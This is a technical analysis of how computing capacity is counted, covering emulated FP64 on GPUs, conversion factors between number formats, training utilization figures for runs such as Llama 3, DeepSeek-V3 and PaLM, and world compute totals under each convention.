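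The scheme needs more multiplications in FP8 because the format has so few fraction bits. According to Matsuoka, it takes three FP8 multiplications for each divisor, plus one for the whole calculation. With twelve divisors, which can be larger than the INT8 ones, the total is 37. Dividing Rubin's FP8 peak by 37 gives a ceiling of 473 teraFLOP/s for emulated FP64. NVIDIA advertises about 200, or 42 percent of that. Matsuoka suggests that much of the difference is the time spent converting inputs into remainders, which the chip does outside its tensor cores.

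### Measured speed of emulated FP64

The AMD researchers timed Ozaki II on three GPUs. The table gives their results for 32,768 × 32,768 matrices, using 16 divisors for INT8 and 12 for FP8.

| GPU | Native FP64, teraFLOP/s | Emulated with INT8 | Emulated with FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 66 | 134 | not measured |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36 | 127 | 67 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 1.1 | 9.1 | 74 |

The GB300 gains 67-fold from FP8 mostly because its native FP64 is very slow. It runs the FP8 program only slightly faster than a B200 does. The study calculates a theoretical limit of 641-fold, but it counts one multiplication per divisor instead of three and uses the FP8 peak that is doubled for sparsity. Correcting both lowers the limit to a little over 100-fold.

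Emulation is much less useful for small matrices. With 1,024 rows and columns, the B200 reached 27 teraFLOP/s natively and 7.7 teraFLOP/s with INT8 emulation. Emulation also takes a lot of memory. With 40,960 rows and columns, the two input matrices and the result take up 37.5 gigabytes, and emulation with 16 divisors needs another 83 gigabytes.

These results give rough conversion factors for large matrices. The B200 and MI355X deliver one emulated FP64 operation for every 35 to 37 operations of peak INT8 throughput. With FP8, the B200 and GB300 deliver one for about every 67 operations of peak throughput. At the INT8 ratio, an H100 would reach only about 55 teraFLOP/s in emulated FP64, less than its native FP64 matrix peak of 67 teraFLOP/s.

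Native FP64 was also faster than the older slicing method in tests on Hopper. *EmuGEMM* (2026) measured 58 teraFLOP/s in native FP64 on a GH200, which contains a Hopper GPU. With eight slices, the paper's own program reached 44 teraFLOP/s and NVIDIA's reached 32. Emulation became attractive with Blackwell, which raised the ratio of INT8 to FP64 speed from about 30 to well over 100, according to *Performance and Numerical Aspects of Decompositional Factorizations with FP64 Floating-Point Emulation* (2025).

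### Whether emulated FP64 should count

TOP500's ban on emulated FP64 covers methods that emulate floating-point arithmetic "in software using integer arithmetic". This wording may not cover FP8 emulation, which multiplies in floating point. But the rules also require a fixed number of double-precision operations, which an FP8 program does not perform.

Chip makers choose the convention that suits their products. NVIDIA publishes an emulated FP64 speed of 200 teraFLOP/s for Rubin alongside the native 33. On its MI430X page, AMD compares that chip's 288 teraFLOP/s in FP64 with Rubin's native 33 and advertises an 8.7-fold advantage. Compared with Rubin's emulated speed, the advantage would be 1.4-fold, and that comparison holds only for matrix multiplication.

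Dataconomy reports that Dan Ernst, who directs supercomputing products at NVIDIA, considers emulation at least as accurate as FP64 tensor cores. Nicholas Malaya of AMD doubts that it works as well in physical simulations as in benchmarks. Accuracy tests in the AMD study, which Malaya worked on, partly support Ernst. With enough divisors, emulated and native results agreed closely, even for matrices that greatly amplify errors. Emulation also gave identical results on all three GPUs, while native FP64 did not.

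Emulation failed in another of the study's tests. The researchers multiplied the columns of one matrix by various powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which leaves the exact product unchanged. Native FP64 gave the same answer as before. The emulated answer became less accurate as the range of powers grew, and was badly wrong once the range extended well beyond 2^34 in each direction. A program whose numbers vary this much would need to rescale them or use native FP64.

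A more serious limitation is that the scheme speeds up only dense matrix multiplication, and ten of the eleven programs in the AMD study depend mainly on other work. The study estimates that on Rubin, FP64 arithmetic would replace memory speed as the limit for about 50 of the 131 pieces of code it measured. On AMD's own MI455X, which has only 5 teraFLOP/s in FP64, the number would be about 100.

Matsuoka argues that programmers can rewrite much of this other work as matrix multiplication too. But in that analysis, with current software, native FP64 units are still better for multiplying a sparse matrix by a single vector. Three-dimensional Fourier transforms, which many simulations rely on, also remain several times slower than memory bandwidth would allow.

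Emulated FP64 is real capacity for dense matrix work, so it could reasonably have its own column. It shouldn't go into a general FP64 total. Adding it to a low-precision total would count the same matrix units twice, since a B200 that spends all its time on emulation has no INT8 capacity left for anything else.

A column for emulated FP64 would also have to include chips with no FP64 hardware. The Ozaki scheme normally uses some FP64 operations to split the inputs and add up the results. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) replaces these with integer instructions that give exactly the same answers, so even a chip designed only for AI could produce FP64 results.

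### Defensible conversion factors

Fixed conversion factors work well within a single class of hardware. The next table shows how much peak throughput changes with each step in precision, using the fastest unit for each format.

| Hardware | FP64 to FP32 | FP32 to 16-bit | 16-bit to 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs with AVX-512 and VNNI, no 16-bit arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| CPUs with AMX | 2 | 16 | 2 |
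| P100 | 2 | 2 | no gain |
| V100 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
| A100 and H100 | 1 | 15 to 16 | 2 |
| RTX 4090 | 64 | 2 | 4 |
| B300 | about 60 | 30 | 2 (FP8) |
| Rubin | 4 | 31 | 4.4 |

For CPUs without matrix units, doubling FP64 speed to estimate FP32 speed is nearly always safe. So is doubling 16-bit speed to estimate 8-bit speed for the A100, the H100 and CPUs with AMX. Converting from FP32 to 16-bit speed is risky unless the analyst knows the type of chip, because the speedup ranges from 1 to 31 times. Using a single multiplier of about 5.6 for all chips minimizes the worst error, but the estimate is still off by that factor for chips at either end of the range.

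Using a single conversion factor causes much larger errors when converting directly from FP64 to 8 bits. The Xeon 8180 speeds up by a factor of 2.7 and the B300 by a factor of about 3,750. The best single factor for both is around 100, which is off by a factor of about 37 for each chip.

In a mixed stock, some of these errors cancel out, but the right factor depends on the mix. Suppose a company owns a million Xeon 8180s and 60,000 H100s. Each group provides about 4 exaFLOP/s in FP32, for a total of 8.1. In the best format of 16 bits or more, the CPUs still provide 4.1 exaFLOP/s and the GPUs provide 59.3, for a total of 63.5. Doubling the FP32 total gives 16.3, and the correct total is 3.9 times that. Multiplying the FP32 total by 16 gives 130, about twice the correct total. The correct factor is 7.8, but it would rise to 14.8 if the company retired the CPUs.

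## How much of peak speed training runs achieve

Published figures for large training runs range from about 15 to 60 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak while the program is running. Including time lost to failures and restarts lowers these figures further. A world total in peak FLOP/s therefore overstates how much training the hardware can do, and no single correction fits every machine.

### The case for peak speed

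Anyone can look up a chip's peak speed in its datasheet. Multiplying it by the number of chips and the time available gives an upper bound on the work any program can do. A regulator can calculate this bound without seeing the program or trusting the owner's measurements. Pilz and colleagues, who rate AI supercomputers by peak speed, add that a slow network is a poor reason to leave a cluster out of a count, because the owner can replace the network for roughly 10 to 20 percent of the cost of the whole system.

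The bound is safe but very loose. The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). At the 16-bit peak the company uses, 2,250 teraFLOP/s per GPU, the cluster could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time, or 1.6 × 10^26 at an FP4 peak six times as high. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which takes only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. An inspector relying on the FP4 peak could not rule out a run nearly 50 times larger than the real one, which would exceed California's threshold of 10^26.

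### The case for achieved speed

Peak speed can be a poor guide to the speed a program achieves, which determines how much training a developer gets. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s at 41 percent of their 16-bit peak. Beam's cluster ran at 21 percent. Meta's cluster had only 17 percent more peak speed than Reflection's (16.2 exaFLOP/s against 13.8), but it trained 2.3 times as fast (6.6 exaFLOP/s against 2.9).

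Peak speed can rank chips in the wrong order. Google's TPU v4 has a lower 16-bit peak than NVIDIA's A100 (275 teraFLOP/s versus 312), yet *TPU v4* (2023), a paper from Google, reports that the TPU is 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast. Google had an interest in that result, but the outside research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Pilz and colleagues, similarly judged AMD's MI300X less useful for large-scale training than NVIDIA's H100 despite the MI300X's higher peak. Pilz and colleagues expect Chinese chips to have the same problem until their software matures.

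The drawback of achieved speed is that someone has to measure it. The owner usually does so, with a formula that may be wrong.

### Where the speed goes

An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second but read only about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, so a program has to perform about 300 operations for each byte it reads to keep the matrix units busy. Large matrix multiplications reach this ratio easily because they use each weight for thousands of tokens. Steps such as normalization, which rescales the numbers between layers, perform only a few operations per byte. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that monitoring software can still show high GPU utilization during such steps, because the GPU is busy moving data.

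Chips working on one model constantly exchange results, and this communication can compete with calculation for the chips' processor blocks. In DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, tokens have to travel between machines to reach the right parts of the network. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, communication took up as many as 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each H800. Reflection found that its normalization code occupied so many processor blocks that data transfers had to wait. Replacing that code shortened each training step by 10 percent.

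**Waiting.** Developers often split a large model into stages and put each stage on different GPUs. Some stages have no work at the start or end of a training step, so their GPUs sit idle. DeepSeek lost 2.06 seconds of every 19.93-second step this way, or about 10 percent. Meta also reports that a single slow GPU can hold up thousands of others.

**Power and heat.** A datasheet peak assumes the maximum clock speed, which a chip can't always sustain. NVIDIA researchers Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, ran large 16-bit matrix multiplications continuously on an H100. Its clock averaged 1.35 GHz, compared with the 1.83 GHz assumed in the peak, so even matrix units busy on every cycle would have reached only 74 percent of the peak. Outdoor heat at midday also made Meta's throughput vary by 1 to 2 percent over the day.

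Matrix units work on blocks of fixed size, so the program pads incomplete blocks with zeros. Pedersen and colleagues found that this padding added 2 to 3 percent to the work on average for large matrices with convenient dimensions. For small matrices it could add more than 50 percent.

### Model and hardware utilization

Recomputation uses chip time without training the model any further. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and these can take up more memory than the GPUs have. The program can discard them and recalculate them during the backward pass. Doing this for the whole model adds a second forward pass, which raises the work from six FLOP per parameter per token to eight.

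Hardware FLOP utilization includes the work of recomputing activations, which model FLOP utilization (MFU) leaves out. A run with a hardware utilization of 40 percent has an MFU of 30 percent if it recomputes all of its activations. MFU is better for estimating the size of a training run, while hardware utilization measures how much of the chips' peak speed the run uses.

The best-known early figure is the 57.8 percent hardware utilization that Google Research's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* reports for PaLM, a 2022 language model trained on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. That corresponds to a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of between 43 and 58 percent, depending on how much the program recomputed.

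MFU also depends on how the developer counts attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the formula that the PaLM team used:

FLOP per token = 6N + 12 × L × H × Q × T

N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads in each layer, Q the size of a head and T the length of the text in tokens. The second term counts the attention calculation, which the usual rule of six leaves out. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses an equivalent formula for a model with 8 billion parameters and texts of 8,192 tokens. The first term comes to 45.0 billion FLOP and the second to 12.9 billion, so including attention raises the MFU of the same run by 29 percent.

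A language model compares each token only with earlier ones, so some developers count only half of the attention calculation. DeepSeek reports that V3's MFU was 43.7 percent counting the full calculation and 38.9 percent counting half.

### Published figures from 2022 to 2026

Epoch AI's guide to estimating training compute suggests assuming 30 percent utilization for language models, and several developers later exceeded that. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 55.2 percent for MegaScale, ByteDance's training system. Recent reports give lower figures. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that a language model averaged about 21 percent in its main training phase and reached 31 percent at best. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports 19 to 21 percent for further training of two small models on Turkish legal texts.

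| Run | Published | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 57.8% (hardware) |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 12,288 GPUs | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 8,000 to 16,000 H100 | 38% to 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2025 | 2,048 H800 | 38.9% or 43.7% |
| Mecellem | 2026 | up to 400 H100 | 18.7% to 20.7% |
| EngGPT2 | 2026 | up to 512 GPUs | about 21% |
| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | 21% |

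Part of the decline probably comes from faster chips. Each of Meta's H100s achieved about 405 teraFLOP/s, or 41 percent of its peak. Each of Reflection's GB300s has a peak 2.3 times as high but achieved about 473 teraFLOP/s, which is 21 percent of its peak and only 17 percent more than the H100 achieved. Beam also needs more communication per operation than Llama 3 because it is a mixture-of-experts model, whereas Llama 3 uses every parameter for every token.

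None of the three runs from 2026 is as large as a frontier run. Beam took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, while Meta's cluster would have performed about 2.8 × 10^25 in 54 days at 41 percent utilization, even with 10 percent downtime. Companies with the largest clusters can put more engineers on tuning, but they also have more chips to coordinate. An estimate for a current frontier run should therefore allow for a range of about 20 to 45 percent of the 16-bit peak.

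Later phases of training usually have lower utilization. Beam's MFU fell to 13.7 percent when Reflection trained it on texts of 32,000 tokens and to 7.7 percent at 512,000. Some of this drop may occur because the MFU formula omits attention, which made up only about 2 percent of the work in Beam's main training phase but takes a larger share when texts are longer. EngGPT2 averaged about 8 percent in its middle phase and stayed well below 10 percent in the final one.

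Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, makes a single utilization figure even less useful. Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning, more than twice the GPU time of Beam's main training phase. For every GPU that updated the model, four to five others ran inference to generate its attempts at the tasks, and memory speed often limits inference. Applying the main phase's 21 percent utilization to all of this GPU time would give a poor estimate of the operations performed.

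### Failures and idle time

MFU is usually measured while a program is running normally, so it leaves out time lost to failures. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a mean time between failures of 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unplanned, but automated restarts kept more than 90 percent of the time productive. ByteDance kept 97 percent of the time productive over three months on 9,600 GPUs. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), however, describes a run that took about 57 days when its measured MFU implied about 25.

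Reflection describes in unusual detail how failures slowed Beam's training. The main training phase restarted 103 times. The median restart took 9.7 minutes, and the program then needed another 34 minutes to get back to 90 percent of its normal speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before it had fully recovered. These slow recoveries lowered the average MFU from 21 to 18 percent. Only 77 percent of the total time went into steps that contributed to the finished model. The rest included restarts, lost work and 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for something else. Dividing Beam's 3.3 × 10^24 operations by what the cluster could have performed in 21.9 days gives 13 percent, well below the 21 percent the company reports for normal running.

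PaLM's figure needs the same caution. The *TPU v4* paper says PaLM sustained 57.8 percent of peak for 50 days, which on 6,144 chips would be 4.2 × 10^24 operations. Training PaLM needed only 2.56 × 10^24, or 3.4 × 10^24 if the whole forward pass were recomputed. So the 57.8 percent is more likely the speed during normal running than an average over the 50 days.

A third ratio is the share of time that an owner's chips have any work to do. Reflection uses only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for its main job and keeps the other eight as spares, which run less important work until they are needed. If those spares are counted, Beam's training achieved about 11 percent of the peak speed of the racks it occupied.

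Even chip makers have trouble measuring utilization across all their machines. Pedersen and colleagues report that when NVIDIA reviewed several of its own large clusters, training MFU averaged about 20 percent over two weeks. MFU figures were available for only a fifth of the workloads.

### A check against hardware counters

Pedersen and colleagues developed a way to measure utilization without knowing anything about the model. NVIDIA's GPUs record the share of clock cycles in which their matrix units are working. Multiplying that share by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed gives an estimate of hardware utilization. In tests with single matrix multiplications, where the correct value was known, the estimate was usually within a few percentage points of it, and correcting for padding made the estimate more accurate.

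They then compared the counters with the MFU that the software reported for 608 training jobs, which an NVIDIA research group ran on 8 to 5,888 H100s in August and September 2025. The averages were almost identical, at 25.1 percent for MFU and 25.0 percent for the counters. But the two measures often differed on individual jobs, and their correlation was only 0.53, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The paper's abstract gives 0.78, which the researchers got after removing 82 jobs whose operations the software had miscounted.

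The jobs they removed had two kinds of error:

- One group of mixture-of-experts models shrank the data before sending it to the experts, but the software calculated the work as if the data were still full-sized. For one job on 288 GPUs, it reported an MFU of 54.3 percent when the counters showed 25.6. The corrected MFU was 18.5 percent, so the original was almost three times too high.
- Another group combined several types of layer, and the software counted them all as the same type. One of these jobs had a reported MFU of 24.5 percent and a counter reading of 15.6.

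Pedersen and colleagues found a different discrepancy in a video-generation model. The software reported 26 percent utilization and the counters showed 34 percent, because the software had left out recomputation. Adding it raised the software's figure to 33 percent. They treat this as correcting the MFU, but under the usual definition, which excludes recomputation, 26 percent was the right MFU and 33 percent is the hardware utilization.

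These errors support one argument for using peak speed, since a developer can unintentionally misreport achieved speed by a factor of three. Counters would give an inspector a more reliable figure, but only if the inspector had access to the machines. Counters also don't record the number format, so they measure a share of peak speed rather than a number of operations.

### DeepSeek-V3 in 16-bit and 8-bit terms

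DeepSeek-V3 shows why an analyst has to choose the number format and the utilization together. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours for the main training phase. From these figures:

work = 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP

time = 2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600 = 9.59 × 10^9 GPU-seconds

speed = 3.29 × 10^24 ÷ 9.59 × 10^9 = 343 teraFLOP/s per GPU

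The H800 has the same peaks as the H100 in these formats, so 343 teraFLOP/s is 34.6 percent of the 16-bit peak of 989 and 17.3 percent of the 8-bit peak of 1,979. DeepSeek's own figures are relative to the 16-bit peak, although V3 did most of its matrix multiplications in FP8.

DeepSeek's lower figure of 38.9 percent is above 34.6 percent, probably because the rule of six leaves out attention. Downtime doesn't explain the difference, because DeepSeek reports a speed of 272.8 billion tokens per day on 2,048 GPUs, and at that rate 14.8 trillion tokens take 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the published total. Either the run had almost no interruptions or DeepSeek calculated the total from the normal training speed.

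Combining a utilization from one format with a peak from another causes large errors. Pairing the 8-bit peak with the 16-bit utilization of 34.6 percent doubles the estimate for V3 to 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and pairing the 16-bit peak with the 8-bit utilization of 17.3 percent halves it to 1.6 × 10^24. An analyst who knew only that V3 trained in FP8 and assumed a typical utilization of 40 percent would get 7.6 × 10^24, which is 2.3 times the correct estimate.

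Neither peak is exactly right for a run that mixes formats. Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak by dividing the total number of operations by the time they would take if each ran at its format's peak speed. If 80 percent of the operations on an H800 were in FP8 and 20 percent in BF16, the effective peak would be 1,649 teraFLOP/s, and V3's utilization would be 21 percent.

Shorter formats lower utilization because they speed up only part of the program. Suppose a program spends half its time on matrix multiplication at full speed and the other half on everything else. The next table shows the effect of speeding up only the multiplication.

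| Format of the multiplications | Time per step | Training speed | Share of that format's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| FP8 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 33% |
| FP4 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 20% |

This simple model closely matches the speedups NVIDIA measured on B200s. The multiplications themselves also gain somewhat less than the peaks imply. In Pedersen and colleagues' results for large matrices on a GB200, FP8 is about 1.8 times as fast as BF16 instead of twice as fast, and FP4 is about 3.4 times as fast instead of four.

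Shorter number formats do not always speed up training. Pedersen and colleagues followed one model's training run on 6,144 GB200s. The run normally used a mixture of FP4, FP8 and BF16, but when engineers switched to BF16 alone to look for bugs, the training speed stayed about the same. MFU rose because it is calculated relative to peak speed, which is lower for BF16.

Some developers avoid the problem by always dividing by the 16-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* does this for FP4 training and notes that the result can exceed 100 percent. The ratio then measures training speed in a common unit and no longer shows how much of the chip's capacity the program uses.

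### CPUs, public supercomputers and distant sites

The two CPU training runs on LineShine reached 15.7 percent of peak for the satellite-image model in BF16 and 24 percent for the atomic model in FP32. Memory speed is probably not the main limit in BF16, because LineShine's processors can read a byte from their fastest memory for every 60 or so operations, compared with every 300 on an H100. Communication explains only part of the loss, since the satellite model would have reached only about 22 percent without communication and data loading. The code for the processors' new matrix units may be less efficient than NVIDIA's.

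The atomic model ran almost as fast on CNIS, which has GPU-type accelerators and a much lower FP32 peak, so CNIS must have reached roughly 35 percent of its peak. Neither model is a language model, so a language model could reach a higher or lower share of peak on the same processors.

The Mecellem project trained language models on MareNostrum 5, a public supercomputer in Barcelona, and reached about 20 percent of peak speed. This figure doesn't carry over to Frontier, in the United States, which has AMD GPUs and different software. It is also weak evidence about training a large model on a whole machine, because the Mecellem models had at most 4 billion parameters and used at most 400 GPUs.

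Training spread over distant sites is even harder to assess. Pilz and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained large models on chips at several campuses, but that public reports almost never describe the networks between them. As a rough example, if two sites each trained a copy of DeepSeek-V3 and exchanged 16-bit gradients for all 671 billion parameters after every step, each would send 1.3 terabytes. That would take 27 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second. Adding this delay to a 20-second step would lower the MFU from 35 to 15 percent. A link ten times as fast would add only 2.7 seconds, and developers can also reduce the delay by exchanging data less often or continuing to calculate during the transfer.

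### HPL and HPCG as substitutes for MFU

Supercomputer benchmarks can't fill these gaps. LineShine reaches 80 percent of its FP64 peak on HPL and 0.8 percent on HPCG, and neither score indicates where between them a training program will fall.

HPL scores are close to peak partly because FP64 arithmetic is slow. A 16-bit program has to supply numbers to the matrix units much faster. An HPL run also lasts hours instead of weeks, so its score reflects little of the time lost to failures in training. HPCG scores are too low to represent training, because HPCG reuses numbers from memory far less than a training program does.

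HPL-MxP is a poor guide to the speed of AI training runs, even though both use low-precision formats. LineShine reached 72 percent of its 16-bit peak on HPL-MxP, more than four times the share it reached in its BF16 training run.

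## World totals recalculated under each convention

Published figures cover three stocks of hardware: the AI chips in Epoch AI's sales estimates, the servers in CAICT's count, and the machines on the TOP500 list. Converting all three to the same number formats shows how much of the difference between world totals comes from the counting rule alone.

### The three stocks and their dates

The stock of AI chips more than doubles in a year, so a total needs a date. You's estimate of cumulative sales is about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, up from about 16 million three months earlier. The 15 million that Epoch AI published in January 2026 therefore probably describes the autumn of 2025. Owners also need time to install the chips. You's estimate of the number operating at the end of 2025 is about 16 million H100e if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million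 if it takes two.

Growth rates bring these figures up to date. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would turn 20 million H100e into about 48 million by early December 2026. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimated that quarterly sales grow about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, starting from the 4 million H100e sold in the last quarter of 2025, the total would reach about 46 million. Extrapolating from the dates on which Epoch AI published its totals gives only 33 to 36 million, which is too low because the totals were already months old when published.

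With the same installation delays, 30 to 38 million H100e were operating in early December. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), a news report, describes more than 60 sites with about 12 million H100e as 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power in July. Dividing 12 million by 27 percent gives a world total of 44 million, but this isn't a valid estimate of deployed computing power because the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

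The later dating also affects the check on China's official figure. About 25 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of March 2026, and a tenth of that is roughly 2,500 exaFLOP/s in FP16, well above the ministry's 1,882. If Chinese owners also take three months to install their chips, the estimate falls to about 1,980, which is again close to the ministry's figure.

CAICT's latest figure for the computing power of the world's ordinary servers is 497 exaFLOP/s in FP32 at the end of 2023. Its figure for 2020 was 313, so the total grew about 17 percent a year and at that rate would reach about 790 by the end of 2026. The TOP500 machines had a combined HPL score of 19.57 exaFLOP/s in November 2026. If the whole list has the same ratio of peak to score as its ten fastest machines had in June, its FP64 peak is about 28 exaFLOP/s.

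### Converting 15 million H100 equivalents

Multiplying the number of H100s by the chip's dense peak in each format gives:

8-bit: 15 × 10^6 × 1,979 × 10^12 = 3.0 × 10^22 OP/s

16-bit: 15 × 10^6 × 989 × 10^12 = 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s

FP32, vector units: 15 × 10^6 × 67 × 10^12 = 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP/s

The H100's total processing performance (TPP) is 15,832, which AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* rounds to 15,800. Fifteen million H100s have a combined TPP of 237 billion.

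The 8-bit total holds for any mix of chips, because it only reverses the division Epoch AI used to calculate H100e. The 16-bit total is nearly as reliable for chips sold through 2025, since most of them run half as fast in 16-bit formats as in 8-bit ones. It will become less reliable as Rubin GPUs spread, because a Rubin counts as 8.8 H100s in FP8 but only 4 in 16-bit formats. If Rubins made up a tenth of the stock, measured in H100e, the 16-bit total would be about 5 percent too high.

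The FP32 line is calculated as if the chips were H100s, but most are not. A B300 counts as 2.3 H100s in 8-bit formats but is only 12 percent faster than one H100 in FP32. The next table therefore adds up NVIDIA's chips by type, using Epoch AI's sales estimates.

| NVIDIA chips sold | Millions | H100e, millions | FP32, exaFLOP/s | FP64, exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800, 2022 and 2023 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 20 | 20 |
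| Hopper for other markets than China, to October 2025 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 288 | 288 |
| H20, 2024 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 42 | 1 |
| Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 | 5.8 to 6.4 | 190 | 3 to 94 |
| Total | 8.8 | 10.6 to 11.1 | 540 | 312 to 403 |

NVIDIA's chips account for about 70 percent of the 15 million H100e. That agrees with Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, which puts NVIDIA's share of the world's AI computing capacity at more than 66 percent. NVIDIA's chips average about 50 teraFLOP/s in FP32 per H100e, compared with 67 for the H100 itself. At that average, 15 million H100e have about 750 exaFLOP/s in FP32, and 20 million have about 1,000. Both totals are probably somewhat high, because they apply NVIDIA's average to TPUs, which do little arithmetic outside their matrix units.

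### Why FP64 needs a count by chip type

The H100's matrix units also reach 67 teraFLOP/s in FP64, so multiplying by 15 million would give about 1,000 exaFLOP/s. The count by chip type gives 312 to 403 exaFLOP/s for NVIDIA. Google's TPUs add nothing, and AMD's GPUs add some, but AMD has a small share of the market. Multiplying by 15 million therefore overstates the FP64 total by a factor of roughly three.

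A better multiplier would not fix this, because chips with the same value in H100e have very different FP64 speeds. One million H100e could be a million H100s with 67 exaFLOP/s in FP64, about 440,000 B300s with half an exaFLOP/s, or 430,000 TPUv7s with none. The Blackwell figure ranges from 3 to 94 exaFLOP/s for the same reason. The low end is the total if every Blackwell GPU sold was a B300, and the high end is the total if every one was a B200.

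The error also grows over time. If all the H100e sold since October 2025 were B300s and TPUs, the 8-bit total would have tripled, while the FP64 total would have risen by a few percent.

### The conversion table

The next table converts each stock into every format. The row below each stock lists the factors used. All totals are peaks in exaFLOP/s (exaOP/s for integer formats), except TPP, which is in billions.

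| Stock | FP64 | FP32 | 16-bit | 8-bit | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million H100e, if all were H100s | not valid | 1,000 | 14,800 | 29,700 | 237 |
| *teraFLOP/s or TPP per H100* | | *67* | *989* | *1,979* | *15,832* |
| 20 million H100e, end of 2025, actual mix | 300 to 450 | 1,000 | 19,800 | 39,600 | 320 to 380 |
| *teraFLOP/s or TPP per H100e* | *15 to 22* | *50* | *989* | *1,979* | *15,832 to 19,000* |
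| Ordinary servers, end of 2023 | 249 | 497 | 497 to 7,950 | 660 to 15,900 | 16 to 127 |
| *multiple of FP32 speed* | *0.5* | *1* | *1 to 16* | *1.33 to 32* | *32 to 256* |
| TOP500, November 2026 | 28 | 28 to 57 | 110 to 420 | 450 to 850 | 3.6 to 6.8 |
| *multiple of FP64 peak* | *1* | *1 to 2* | *4 to 15* | *16 to 30* | *128 to 240* |

The low server factors apply to older CPUs with only vector units, and the high ones apply to Intel CPUs with AMX matrix units. AMX arrived in 2023, so few servers in CAICT's 2023 stock can have had it, and the true totals for that year must be close to the low end.

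The TOP500 factors come from two kinds of machine, LineShine and a cluster of H100s, and don't fit every machine on the list. Frontier's GPUs, for example, gain no speed from going to 8 bits. The TOP500 row also overlaps with the row for AI chips, because both count the NVIDIA GPUs in machines like Microsoft's Eagle. The overlap is at most about 2 percent of the AI total in 16-bit formats.

The TPP of the AI chips is given as a range because a B300's TPP, which is based on its FP4 speed, is 50 percent higher than its 8-bit speed implies. If every Blackwell GPU sold by the end of 2025 were a B300, the world's TPP would be about 20 percent higher than 8-bit speeds imply.

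A TPP threshold can also remove chips from the count altogether. AI 2027 considers only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000 and a minimum TPP relative to their area. NVIDIA's H20 has a TPP of about 2,400 and Google's TPU v5e about 3,200, so neither qualifies. The H100, H200, H20 and Google's two v5 chips supplied 3.34 million H100e in 2024, of which the rule would exclude 0.43 million, or 13 percent.

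Epoch AI has changed how it defines an H100 equivalent. An earlier estimate of how many chips each company owned used FP16 speed, so a series that joins the old and new figures would count Google's older TPU v4 chips as twice as many H100 equivalents before the change as after it.

### How the convention changes shares

CAICT estimated that the world's servers provided 313 exaFLOP/s in FP32 in 2020. If we add 15 million H100s, which provide 1,000 exaFLOP/s in FP32, CPUs account for 24 percent of the total. In 16-bit formats, the same H100s provide 14,800 exaFLOP/s, while CPUs without 16-bit arithmetic stay at 313, so the CPUs' share falls to 2 percent.

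Current stocks change the result because AI chips have multiplied much faster than servers, while a larger share of servers now have matrix units. The table uses 48 million H100e of AI chips and 790 exaFLOP/s of servers for December 2026. It assumes that AI chips sold since 2025 have about 33 teraFLOP/s in FP32 per H100e, as Blackwell GPUs do, and that CPUs without AMX run INT8 four times as fast as FP32.

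| CPUs' share of servers and AI chips together | No CPUs with AMX | AMX on a quarter of CPU capacity | AMX on all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 16-bit | 1.6% | 7% | 21% |
| 8-bit | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| TPP | 3% | 8% | 21% |

In FP64, the server CPUs would make up between 35 and 55 percent of the world's computing power, depending on how many recent GPUs were B200s. Under a different convention, their share can be less than 2 percent.

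If CPUs with Intel's AMX matrix units made up a quarter of all CPUs' FP32 capacity, they would supply 84 percent of the CPUs' 16-bit capacity. For a 16-bit total that includes servers, the number of servers with AMX therefore matters far more than the total number of servers. That count should exclude CPUs from other makers unless they have their own matrix units.

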